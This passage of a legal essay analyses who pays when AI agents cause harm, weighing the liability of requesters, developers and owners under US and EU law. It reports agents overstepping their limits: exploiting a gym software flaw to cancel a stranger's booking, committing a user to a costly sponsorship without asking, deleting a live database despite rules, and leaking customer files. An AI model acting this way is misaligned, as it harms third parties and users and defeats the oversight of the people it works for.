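The best-known court decision on careless reliance is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, said that he had taken ChatGPT for a search engine and could not imagine it fabricating cases. As Pearson recounts, he had even asked ChatGPT about the cases, and it had replied that they were real and that he could find them in legal databases. The judge still found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because they kept defending the citations,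 and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

In *United States v. Cohen*, a 2024 case from the same court, a lawyer filed fake citations generated by Google's Bard chatbot. The judge considered him negligent, "perhaps even grossly negligent", but did not sanction him, because he had believed in good faith that the cases came from a reputable source. Pearson takes this as a sign that courts may be lenient with careless users of AI. The case is fairly weak support for that view, because the lawyer hadn't used Bard himself. His client had, and the lawyer thought that another lawyer had supplied the cases.

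Both judges were also deciding whether to punish someone for bad faith towards the court, not whether a careless user of AI must compensate an injured person. A client harmed by such a brief would bring a separate claim for malpractice, where ordinary carelessness is enough. *Mata* is good evidence that a professional can't hand over the duty to check, but weaker evidence about what a member of the public owes to strangers.

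Schwartz's case also involved a chatbot, whose work is comparatively easy to check. He had the citations in front of him and could have looked them up before filing. Bird learned of the cancellation only after it had become irreversible. Users of an agent have to take much of their care before it acts, when they decide what to request and what access to give it.

The Australian Signals Directorate advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to avoid giving them broad access, and to have a person review and approve their actions, particularly where other users may be affected. Such advice isn't law, but a court could treat it as evidence of what a reasonable user does. The Directorate published this advice in August, so Bird could not have read it in April.

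It is hard to fault the requester for his first request. A person who asks for a place in a pilates class does not expect the agent to exploit a software flaw, and he had seen no sign in his earlier restaurant bookings that it might.

His second request is easier to criticise. By then he knew that the agent would get round the gym's rules to find him a place. He was also asking for something that tends to disadvantage someone else, since people usually move up a waiting list only when somebody ahead of them drops out or loses their turn. He may have imagined a legitimate way to do it, or meant only to ask whether one existed. But he could easily have added "without affecting anyone else's booking", and he could have foreseen that the agent might use an unfair method, even if he couldn't have predicted which one.

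The stranger's claim would still probably fail, because losing a place on the waiting list for a pilates class is not a loss that negligence law normally compensates. If the list had been for a hospital scan and the delay had made someone seriously ill, the same careless sentence could have led to a large award of damages.

### Asking for the unlawful result

If Bird had told the agent to cancel a stranger's booking, he would be liable much as if he had cancelled it himself, even if the agent chose the method. Under agency law, a person who authorises a human agent to commit a wrong is likewise liable for it, along with the agent.

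A requester's deliberate instruction to do harm can also protect the company that made the software from liability. Pearson cites *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software for screening job applicants. The court remarked that a vendor would not be liable for discrimination if a customer intentionally manipulated its software to discriminate. The remark was not part of the decision and is not binding, but it fits the general reluctance to hold toolmakers liable for a customer's deliberate misuse.

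Liability is harder to establish when the requester never asks for anything unlawful but would rather not know how the agent gets its results. Pearson would count a user as reckless if the user had actually thought of the possibility of the wrongful act and ignored it. This is hard to prove from a short prompt, so the messages that follow matter more. A user who learns that the agent cancelled a stranger's booking and replies "great, do the next one" has come close to adopting the cancellation. In the law of agency, someone who knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorised act can become responsible for it as though they had authorised it from the start.

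On the reported facts, Bird did the opposite. He asked the agent to reverse the cancellation and had it alert the gym, which suggests he hadn't wanted a stranger removed. The earlier bookings are less clear. If he kept those classes knowing how the agent had obtained them, that would count against him, even though he hadn't asked it to break any rule. Computer-crime law would determine whether the agent's use of an unprotected function amounted to a break-in.

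### Should requesters pay?

The requester chooses the goal. Axios observes that across dozens of AI breaches, people defined the objective and agents improvised the means. The requester also usually gains from the result, while in Bird's case the person who lost a place gained nothing. Requesters can narrow what they ask for, often with a few extra words, but they have less reason to do so if somebody else always pays for the harm. Bird was also running an open-source tool with another company's model, so a victim could find him much more easily than whoever was responsible for how the two behaved together.

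A person who chooses an agent's goal has only limited control over how the agent pursues it. An ordinary user can't list everything an agent might do to get her a place in a class, and she wouldn't use an agent if she had to.

The requester may also get more than her share of the blame because she is the human closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that human operators of automated systems can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology and its makers, even when the operators had little control over what happened. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although reliance on automation had left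 them with less practice at flying by hand.

This worry doesn't apply equally to every requester. Airline pilots can't choose whether their aircraft has an autopilot, but Bird chose his agent, connected it to his accounts and could have stopped using it after the first surprise.

Pearson would protect most users with a "negligence shield". An end user would not be liable for an AI system's wrongful act unless the victim proved that the user was at least reckless. If the user was merely careless, liability would shift to the company that developed the AI or, if a different company put it on the market, to that one. Pearson's main reason is that AI is new, opaque and hard to understand, so ordinary users can't reasonably be expected to know its dangers. Pearson also argues that because users can't tell which requests are dangerous, fear of liability would make them avoid many harmless ones,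 whereas developers know more about what goes wrong and can block it more precisely.

A victim could overcome the shield by proving that the user had expertise in AI, that the same model had already done similar wrongs under the user's supervision, or that the user had purposely chosen a model obviously designed to be dangerous. Bird would probably lose the shield. Men's Fitness identifies him as head of AI at Affinda, an Australian technology company, and the agent had already misused the gym's software once before he made the second request. A retired teacher with the same chat history would not count as an expert but might still lose the shield because of the earlier misuse.

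The shield has some weaknesses. Pearson suggests that a company could remove it by making every user take a tutorial on the system's dangers when signing up. This might teach users something, but it would also let companies shift most of the liability back to them after a few minutes of training, and a tutorial can't enable someone to predict what an agent will do. Pearson also writes mainly about chatbots and image generators, where a company normally sells the product. With an agent like Bird's, it is less clear who would replace the user as defendant.

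Even when such a company exists, the victim may be unable to make it pay. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if they consider AI socially useful. The victim would then have to prove that the maker was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system. If the maker was careful and the shield protected a careless user, the victim would get nothing.

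Herbosch distinguishes victims who chose to rely on AI, like a driver who decides to use a self-driving car, from those who had no say, like a patient whose hospital uses AI without her knowledge. Herbosch argues that liability rules have to take account of how much control each had. Heyneman is like the driver because he lost money through an agent he had set to work himself, and it is fair to ask how carefully he used the agent. The stranger on the gym's waiting list had no say, like the patient.

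Users' ignorance of how these systems work is a good reason to let them recover from a developer whose product misled them. But an outsider harmed by the system understands it no better and never chose to use it, so the user's ignorance is a poor reason to leave the outsider unpaid. A fairer rule would let the outsider recover from a careless requester, who could then seek a contribution from the developer if a defect had played a part.

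That rule should still require very little of the customer with the leaking boots. She did not choose the shop's agent and could not see which files it could open, and a refund is a very ordinary thing to request from a shop. Unless she tried to trick the agent into sending her the other customers' details, it is hard to think of anything she should have done differently.

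## When the developer is liable

If the customer with the leaking boots owes nothing, the man who lost $3,000 may sue the companies that built the refund agent for negligence or for supplying a defective product.

Some senior American officials hope to rely largely on such lawsuits to keep AI safe. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, expect existing liability law to work better than new rules. But few precedents establish who pays when an agent causes harm, or how careful a developer has to be.

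### Is an agent a product?

A product-liability claim requires a product. A toaster clearly is one, as the lawyers Berbari and Laws point out, but American courts developed this law for physical goods and have often treated software as a service or as information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia sued its publisher. A federal appeals court rejected their product-liability claim because the fault lay in the book's ideas rather than its paper and binding. However, the court suggested that software might be a product if it failed to do what its makers designed it to do.

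The best-known ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company, its founders and Google in Florida in 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that he had become dependent on the company's chatbots. In May 2025, a federal trial judge refused to dismiss most of the case and, as the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes, allowed the product-liability claim to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claim concerned its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not where it concerned ideas expressed in the conversations. The judge also allowed claims against Google to proceed, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component.

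When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case at this stage, the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers only whether the law would give her a remedy. The judge did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused the death. No jury considered either point, because the parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, on terms they did not publish. The website Humanoid Liability therefore overstates the decision when it describes it as a ruling that AI software is a product "subject to strict liability".

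One trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, concludes that courts have not definitively classified AI as a product. It also notes that a claim surviving a motion to dismiss is already expensive for the company, because jurors readily understand arguments about foreseeable harm and unreasonable design.

Product liability law arguably fits agents better than chatbots. The mushroom book gave its readers information and they decided what to eat, whereas the Davos agent agreed to pay for a sponsorship while its user was asleep. That agreement is hard to see as an idea or an expression, so a court that followed *Garcia* would have less trouble separating design from speech for an agent than for a chatbot.

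### What counts as a defect

The law firm Anderson Kill lists three general types of product defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if the maker built it incorrectly, a design defect if its design was wrong, and a marketing defect if the maker gave inadequate warnings. An agent's customers normally all get the same software, so a complaint about an agent will usually concern its design or its warnings.

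American courts use two main tests for a design defect, and some states allow either.

- **Risk-utility.** The plaintiff identifies a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk. The court weighs the harm that the alternative would have prevented against its cost, including any loss of usefulness. The design is defective if leaving out the alternative made the product not reasonably safe.
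- **Consumer expectations.** The design is defective if the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a reasonably foreseeable way.

Suppose the Davos agent's builder had not required it to get confirmation before spending money. Under the risk-utility test, Heyneman could propose an alternative design in which the agent messages the user and waits for approval before committing him to more than, say, $500. The risk was foreseeable, since any agent that can negotiate may agree to a bad price. The pause would have delayed him by one night at most. The builder would have trouble arguing that this design was impractical, particularly if competing agents already used it.

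The plaintiff would have a much weaker case if he proposed an agent that asked for confirmation before every email. The agent might have needed forty replies that night, which would have made it far less useful. A plaintiff therefore has to be fairly precise about where the confirmation step belongs. The PocketOS deletion is an easier case, because pausing before erasing a live database and its backups takes a few seconds and the deletion is very hard to undo.

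The consumer-expectations test should also favour Heyneman. Most people would expect any assistant to ask before spending $31,000 of their money. The test is less helpful when ordinary people have no settled expectations. Few people could say what a coding agent should do when it finds an access token in an unrelated file, so PocketOS would probably do better with the risk-utility test.

A confirmation step is usually part of the agent builder's software, not the language model inside it. In that case, the model developer is more like a parts supplier. Under American law, a parts supplier is generally liable if the part itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it into the finished product and this made the product defective. A model might count as a defective part if it ignores a builder's instruction to wait for approval, but probably not if it waits whenever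 the software tells it to.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill that the advocacy group wrote for state legislatures, would settle several of these points. It would treat the most capable models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider, among other factors, whether it let a person working with it interactively approve each action, and whether people could realistically use the controls. A confirmation button that appears so often that nobody reads the message would not be enough to clear the developer.

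Heyneman may not get his money back even if the product was clearly defective. In most American states, strict product liability covers bodily injury and damage to other property, but not a purely financial loss. The man who lost $3,000 would have the same problem. PocketOS could argue that its database was property, although courts have disagreed about whether data counts.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes extending the duty of care in negligence to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. This might help Shambaugh, the maintainer an agent publicly attacked. It would help Heyneman less, because agreeing to an expensive sponsorship is a mistake that doesn't much resemble a crime.

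### Warnings and causation

A developer can also be liable for a reasonably safe design if it failed to warn users about a risk it knew or should have known about. The plaintiff must then show that a warning would have made a difference. In a lawsuit against OpenAI over the death of Shamblin, a ChatGPT user, for example, the plaintiffs allege that the company did not warn users about psychological dependency. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), they argue that a proper warning would have made users more sceptical and prompted help from real people, which would have prevented the death.

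For the Davos agent, an adequate warning might have been "this agent can commit you to payments without asking". Heyneman could argue that he would then have set a limit or stayed awake. But a warning to the user does not protect outsiders. The stranger on the gym's waiting list would still have lost the place even if Bird had read a warning. Courts also generally do not let a maker rely on a warning if a reasonable change in design could have removed the danger.

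Causation is unusually easy to prove when the complaint is about a missing confirmation step. Heyneman said he could not pay 24,000 francs, so he would very probably have refused if the agent had asked him. A complaint about how the developer trained the model would be much harder to prove.

Some courts address a similar difficulty with ordinary products by applying a malfunction doctrine. If a new car's brakes fail on the way home from the showroom, a jury may infer a defect without knowing which part broke. Ramakrishnan would extend this doctrine to negligence claims involving AI. A victim's claim could go to a jury without further proof if the model did something that closely resembled an intentional wrong or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

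### The European Union's new directive

Whether software is a product will soon matter much less in Europe, because the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) expressly includes software, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products.

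A product is defective under the new directive if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectations test, but the standard is what the public may reasonably expect, not what the particular victim expected. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

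The manufacturer can also be responsible for defects that arise after the sale. It usually has a defence if the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market, but it loses that defence if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the software was still under its control. Companies update most commercial agents over the internet, so this exception will often apply.

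Suppose that a family asks an agent to tidy up their home computer and it erases fifteen years of photographs. If they sue and present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the agent was defective in any of three situations:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence;
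- the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- the agent obviously malfunctioned during reasonably foreseeable use.

The family could probably rely on the last of these. If a defect is established and typically causes the kind of damage that occurred, the court also presumes causation. A further presumption applies to victims who, despite the disclosure, face excessive difficulties, especially because the technology is complex. They need only show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

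These rules greatly reduce the burden of proof, but only for some victims. Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. They cannot claim for purely financial losses or breaches of privacy by themselves. The family with the photographs could claim. Heyneman, PocketOS and the man whose bank details leaked mostly could not, even if the same events had happened in Europe. The directive therefore suits harm from robots and medical software better than most of the harm that agents have caused so far.

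The directive takes effect through national legislation, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. Some details will vary by state, such as whether producers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. If a state is late, victims generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they may be unable to extend that law to software if its wording clearly covers only physical goods.

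In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which might have helped the people this one leaves out. It dealt with claims based on fault under national law. AI Standard of Care, a website on AI liability, reports that it would have let courts order disclosure and presume causation when a breach of AI rules had led to harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement among member states, and it confirmed the withdrawal that October. Victims of financial harm must still prove fault and causation under rules that differ by country.

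### Negligence or strict liability

Product liability is not always strict, because under the risk-utility test a plaintiff may have to show that a better design was possible, which is close to proving negligence. Some scholars and legislators therefore want developers to pay for certain harms even if no one can identify a defect.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, made an influential case for this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In a negligence case, the plaintiff normally names a precaution the defendant should have taken. The plaintiff can do this when a builder gives an agent too much access, but has no precaution to name when a model turns out to be dangerous in a way that nobody yet knows how to prevent. Courts also rarely ask whether the developer should have withheld the model. A developer that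 took all the usual precautions could therefore release a risky model and pay nothing for the harm it causes.

Agents make the problem worse. Weil warns in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) that an agent might do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, also questions whether negligence law is adequate for such cases.

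The economic argument for strict liability is that people do too much of an activity when others bear part of its cost. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI applies this argument to AI companies and concludes that they should be strictly liable, at least for harm caused by the inherent danger of building systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable behaviour. A developer that expected to pay for such harm would have a reason to look for precautions courts had not thought of.

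Courts already impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting. The activity must remain highly risky even with reasonable care, and courts also consider how common it is. Weil thinks they could apply this doctrine to some AI development without new legislation. Ryan Calo predicts that courts would be reluctant, which seems more realistic, at least for ordinary agents, because using one to book a class is far less dangerous than blasting. Weil's argument is more plausible for training the most powerful models, which only a few companies do.

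Some who want more liability would keep negligence. Ramakrishnan would develop it through the malfunction doctrine and a wider duty of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have considered a statutory duty for developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would also rely on reasonableness, making developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

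### Three proposals for the United States

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate, would create a federal product-liability claim for AI systems. The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, a discussion draft that Representative Lori Trahan released on October 7, 2026, concerns harm that agents cause. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill for states that covers only disasters.

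| Proposal | Who may sue | For what harm | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Individuals, classes of individuals, and state and federal attorneys general | Physical injury, property damage, financial or reputational injury, serious emotional harm | There was no defect; someone else's substantial modification was the only cause. In warning claims, the risk was obvious or unforeseeable |
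| CLAIM Act draft | Third parties whom an agent harms | Harm that a developer's agent causes | Reasonable care is not a defence |
| ARCH Act | Anyone who suffers catastrophic harm, and the state attorney general | At least 100 deaths or 500 substantial injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or over $1 billion in property damage | The model did not cause the harm. For openly released models, the harm was unforeseeable or came more than five years after release |

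Under the AI LEAD Act, a victim can bring a claim by proving careless design, careless failure to warn, breach of an express promise about the product, or a defective condition that made the product unreasonably dangerous. Only the last ground is expressly strict, and it applies even if the developer took "all possible care". Victims claiming careless design must also identify a reasonable alternative, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. It is unclear whether the bill extends this requirement to strict claims. If it does, strict liability will help victims less than the wording suggests.

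The bill's definition of harm may be its most important part for victims of agents. It includes financial injury, so Heyneman and the man with the empty bank account could sue even though nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. PocketOS might not be able to sue, because although the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", the section on who may sue lists individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general, but not companies.

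Stanciuc reports that the CLAIM draft goes further by removing reasonable care as a defence. This would help an outsider like the stranger on the waiting list, who cannot be expected to know how a developer tested its model. Trahan released it as a discussion draft, so its terms may change before she introduces a bill.

The ARCH Act would cover only models that are capable of causing catastrophic harm and whose developers used more than about 10²⁶ calculations in a training run. Harm from separate accidents could be added up over twelve months, so a hundred deaths in a hundred incidents would count. A victim would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The bill would exempt deployers, end users and universities from this form of liability but leave them open to claims under other laws. It would also void contract terms that pass a developer's liability to them.

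The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) justifies strict liability partly by arguing that victims cannot see companies' private choices about design, training and safety. This is a real problem, but disclosure and presumptions, which the European directive uses, can also address it. A better reason for the ARCH Act is that some disasters might happen even if the developer had nothing to hide and had taken every reasonable precaution.

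### Objections and replies

Developers will often argue that they could not have foreseen what an agent did, and Abungu (2026) notes that it seems unfair to blame someone for a freak accident. The AI LEAD Act partly addresses this argument by defining a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in it. Under the institute's product-liability bill, it would not matter whether anyone had foreseen the specific output. Developers cannot take precautions against something they cannot imagine, but they can still test a model for longer, release it to fewer people, or withhold the tools that would let it do serious damage. It also seems fairer for the company that profits from an unpredictable system to bear the loss than for a stranger to.

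That reply is less convincing if the type of harm was unknown, not just its details. Many European countries have long accepted a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. That defence should now rarely succeed for agents. After the PocketOS deletion, no developer can plausibly say that nobody knew a coding agent might delete the wrong data.

A related complaint is that developers would be liable for their customers' crimes. If someone buys a kitchen knife and stabs a neighbour, the buyer is responsible, not the knife maker. Ferguson made a similar argument in his dissent over Rytr's fake reviews. But unlike a knife maker, the company running a model can often detect a harmful request and block it. The Institute for Law & AI argued in a 2023 statement to the Senate that existing law would do too little to deter malicious misuse. The AI LEAD Act's strict route takes a middle course.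 It covers products that are unreasonably dangerous when people use or misuse them in a reasonably foreseeable way, so it would not make developers liable for every criminal use.

The ARCH Act has no such limit for models the developer keeps under its own control. If a terrorist used one to build a biological weapon, the developer would be strictly liable for the deaths. The usual justification is that the terrorist could never compensate hundreds of families, so the families need another source of money. That alone doesn't show that the developer should pay. The argument also depends on the developer being able to test the model for dangerous knowledge and restrict who can use it.

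Open-weight models make it harder to decide when the developer is liable. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lets anyone download the model, change it and remove its safety training. The developer can't monitor or recall those copies. Axios asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model in the cloud and the agent harms another company.

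Under the AI LEAD Act, the developer escapes strict liability if a substantial modification was the sole cause of the harm. But a change counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. The institute's product-liability bill is similar and makes the developer prove that the exception applies. It is well known in the industry that people remove safety training from open models, so a developer would struggle to show that it could not have anticipated this. The exception would become harder to use as a type of tampering became more common. This is harsh on anyone who publishes a model for research, but the person who removed the safeguards may be anonymous or abroad, and the developer chose to make the release irreversible.

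The ARCH Act is slightly less strict with developers of open models, who would be liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. The European directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in the software. OpenClaw might therefore be exempt when a volunteer project gives it away but covered when a company sells an agent based on it.

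The remaining objection is that liability will slow down useful AI. In April 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit when people could sue developers over disasters. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill would protect a developer that had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Such limits could serve the public as well as developers. Users keep much of the benefit of a good agent, so a developer that has to pay for all the harm may hold back products that would do more good than harm. One large claim might also put a small agent builder out of business.

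Supporters of strict liability reply that a developer should pay for the harm its product causes, and that it can pass some of that cost on in its prices. A safe agent would then cost less to sell than a dangerous one. Limiting the rule to large developers, as the ARCH Act does, would protect small companies. Publishing a safety report, as SB 3444 would require, gives a developer much less reason to fix a problem than having to pay for the damage does.

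However, strict liability works best for losses that a developer can afford, such as an emptied bank account or a deleted database. Once the possible damages exceed everything a company owns, the risk of even greater harm gives it no further incentive to be careful, and many victims go unpaid. Lawfare notes that Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage, and that an AI system might do worse. No AI company could pay for that by itself. The AI LEAD Act and the CLAIM draft are aimed at losses closer to what a developer can afford, while the ARCH Act applies mainly to disasters that could bankrupt the company responsible.

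## When the owner is liable

For the man who lost $3,000, the shop is the obvious company to sue. It held his bank details and decided which files the refund agent could open, and he can find it more easily than whoever trained the model. He could argue that the shop ran the agent carelessly. He could also argue that the shop must pay for the agent's mistake as it would for a clerk's, even if it ran the agent carefully.

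### Carelessness in running an agent

A shop can be careless in choosing an agent, configuring it, giving it access or supervising it. It might put a tool designed to answer questions about opening hours in charge of refunds. It might give the agent the whole refund file and let it attach anything to an email. Or it might ignore a customer who reported last month that the agent had sent her somebody else's receipt. That complaint would be very strong evidence of carelessness, because after reading it the shop could hardly call another leak unforeseeable.

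American judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose that without limits on its access, the refund agent has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a leak that costs customers $100,000, an expected loss of $5,000 a year. If a technician can restrict the agent to one customer's row for $1,500, the shop is careless not to pay for it. The formula doesn't require the shop to have an employee read all 3,000 refund emails a month, which would cost $30,000 a year at two minutes per email and $25 an hour.

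Nobody knows these numbers so exactly, and judges rarely do the calculation. But it shows why a victim's strongest argument against an owner is often that the agent had too much access: narrowing access costs little and reduces both the chance and the size of a leak. A small shop can't test a language model, and a court might well let it rely on the agent builder's promise that customers would receive only their own records. But the shop doesn't need any expertise to ask why a refund agent can open everyone's bank details.

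*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the dispute over a bereavement fare, is an early example of such a claim. The tribunal rejected the separate-entity defence and held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. It found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the airline's website more than another.

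Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, sees the case as a potential precedent for holding companies to a duty of care for their chatbots. The decision has limited authority because it came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims and does not bind other courts. Air Canada also told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't settle whether a company is liable when a system it tested thoroughly still goes wrong.

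### Treating the agent as an employee

If a human clerk had emailed the spreadsheet, a court would apply vicarious liability in three steps.

1. **Relationship.** The clerk is an employee, whose work the shop can control in detail, and not an independent contractor.
2. **Wrong.** The clerk committed a tort, here by carelessly attaching the file.
3. **Scope.** The clerk did it in the course of the job.

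The shop then owes the victim whatever the clerk owes.

Many disputes are about scope. Courts distinguish a detour, a small departure from the job, from a frolic, in which the employee abandons the job for his own purposes. A delivery driver who turns off his route to buy a sandwich and hits a cyclist is on a detour, and his employer pays. If he hits the cyclist while driving the van sixty miles to visit his brother, he is on a frolic, and the cyclist can't recover from the employer on this basis. Courts consider distance, time and purpose, but there is no exact line between the two.

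An employer doesn't avoid liability simply by forbidding the act. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver damaged a rival's bus by pulling across its path, although his employer's written instructions forbade obstructing other buses. The company still had to pay, because he was doing his job, only badly. AI agents can have written rules too, as the one that deleted PocketOS's database did. By the reasoning in *Limpus*, an owner that writes "never email customer lists" into an agent's instructions has taken a precaution but has not put the leak outside the agent's job.

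Software meets the control requirement quite well, since an owner can restrict an agent more tightly than an employer can restrict any employee. The requirement of a wrong is still hard to meet, because an agent owes the victim no duty it could breach.

The idea of a frolic doesn't fit agents either. Courts release the employer partly because the employee was pursuing his own ends, and the victim can still sue the employee. An agent isn't pursuing its own ends, and the victim can't sue it. Yao nevertheless uses the idea to release the user when an agent drifts, which seems too generous if the user is also the owner.

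*Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) is a better guide. A drunken Coast Guard sailor, returning at night to his ship, opened valves on the drydock holding it and damaged the dock. This did nothing useful for his employer, but the court held the government liable because the accident was characteristic of its activities. Strange and pointless acts are fairly characteristic of running AI agents, so the same reasoning could make owners liable for them.

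Liability under German law depends less on the worker's fault. Under section 831 of the Civil Code, an employer is liable for harm that a worker unlawfully causes in doing the job, even if the worker was not careless. But the employer is not liable if it proves that it chose and supervised the worker properly. A court could extend this rule to agents without having to find that software was careless, although the section's wording assumes a human worker. The man who lost $3,000 would not have to prove that the shop was careless, but he would still lose if the shop proved that it had chosen and supervised the agent properly.

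### Ayres and Balkin's objective standards

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose a way to deal with the missing fault. They point out that legal rules often don't depend on anyone's state of mind. A contract means what a reasonable person would take it to mean, whatever a party privately intended, and a driver who does his best but falls below the ordinary standard is still negligent.

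One proposal relies on two existing legal techniques. A court could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. It could also hold the people who design and use the program to an objective standard, usually reasonable care, regardless of what they intended. The standard would be higher where it is already higher for humans, so a firm that used an agent to manage clients' money as a fiduciary would owe them the highest care. Gervais and Nay (2026) likewise argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without making the system a legal person.

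Ayres and Balkin argue that when the law requires proof of a state of mind, the best reason is usually to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a person accused of making threats understood their effect, because a purely objective test might frighten others out of lawful speech. A program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence, but its owner can be. A newspaper that had to pay for every error by its research agent might stop using it for stories about powerful people. Ayres and Balkin reply to a related point, that readers may have a right to receive what AI writes, by noting that readers' interests don't lower the standard for human speakers.

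Their central principle is that people generally should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. Its effect depends on whose conduct the court examines. Suppose the shop chose a well-tested agent, limited its access sensibly and checked its emails regularly, but the agent still leaked the file. If the court asks whether the shop behaved reasonably, the man gets nothing, although he would have been paid if a clerk had made the same mistake. If the court instead asks whether a reasonable clerk would have attached the file, the shop has to pay, because a reasonable clerk would not have done so.

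Ayres and Balkin give some support to each approach. They compare people who use AI to employers under vicarious liability, but they also write that objective standards for AI require the people behind it to take reasonable care and reduce risk. Only the comparison with a clerk fully satisfies their principle.

Under that comparison, if clerks would have leaked fifty files and the agent leaks one, the owner still pays for the one, just as an employer pays for the single mistake of an excellent clerk. This could seem unfair to the owner, but avoiding the other forty-nine claims is a good reward for switching to the agent. The comparison is harder to apply where no human does similar work, because the court has no ordinary clerk to compare the agent with.

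### Google's AI summaries

German courts have held a company responsible for its AI system's output without comparing the system to an employee. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop showing false claims about two publishing companies in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a publisher's name. Users who accepted the suggestion saw a summary that began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to subscription traps. The system had mixed in information about unrelated firms.

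In Germany, search engines normally have to act against unlawful content only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation, because other people wrote the content. The Munich court treated the AI summary as Google's own statement because its wording and structure were new and it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence the algorithms, so the court attributed the output to Google. The court rejected the argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly.

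Google also suggested that such liability would make AI in search impossible, but the court found that it had not backed this up. Schneier estimates that there are 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10 per cent and five trillion searches a year, though this assumes that every search produces a summary. He accepts that most of the errors are harmless.

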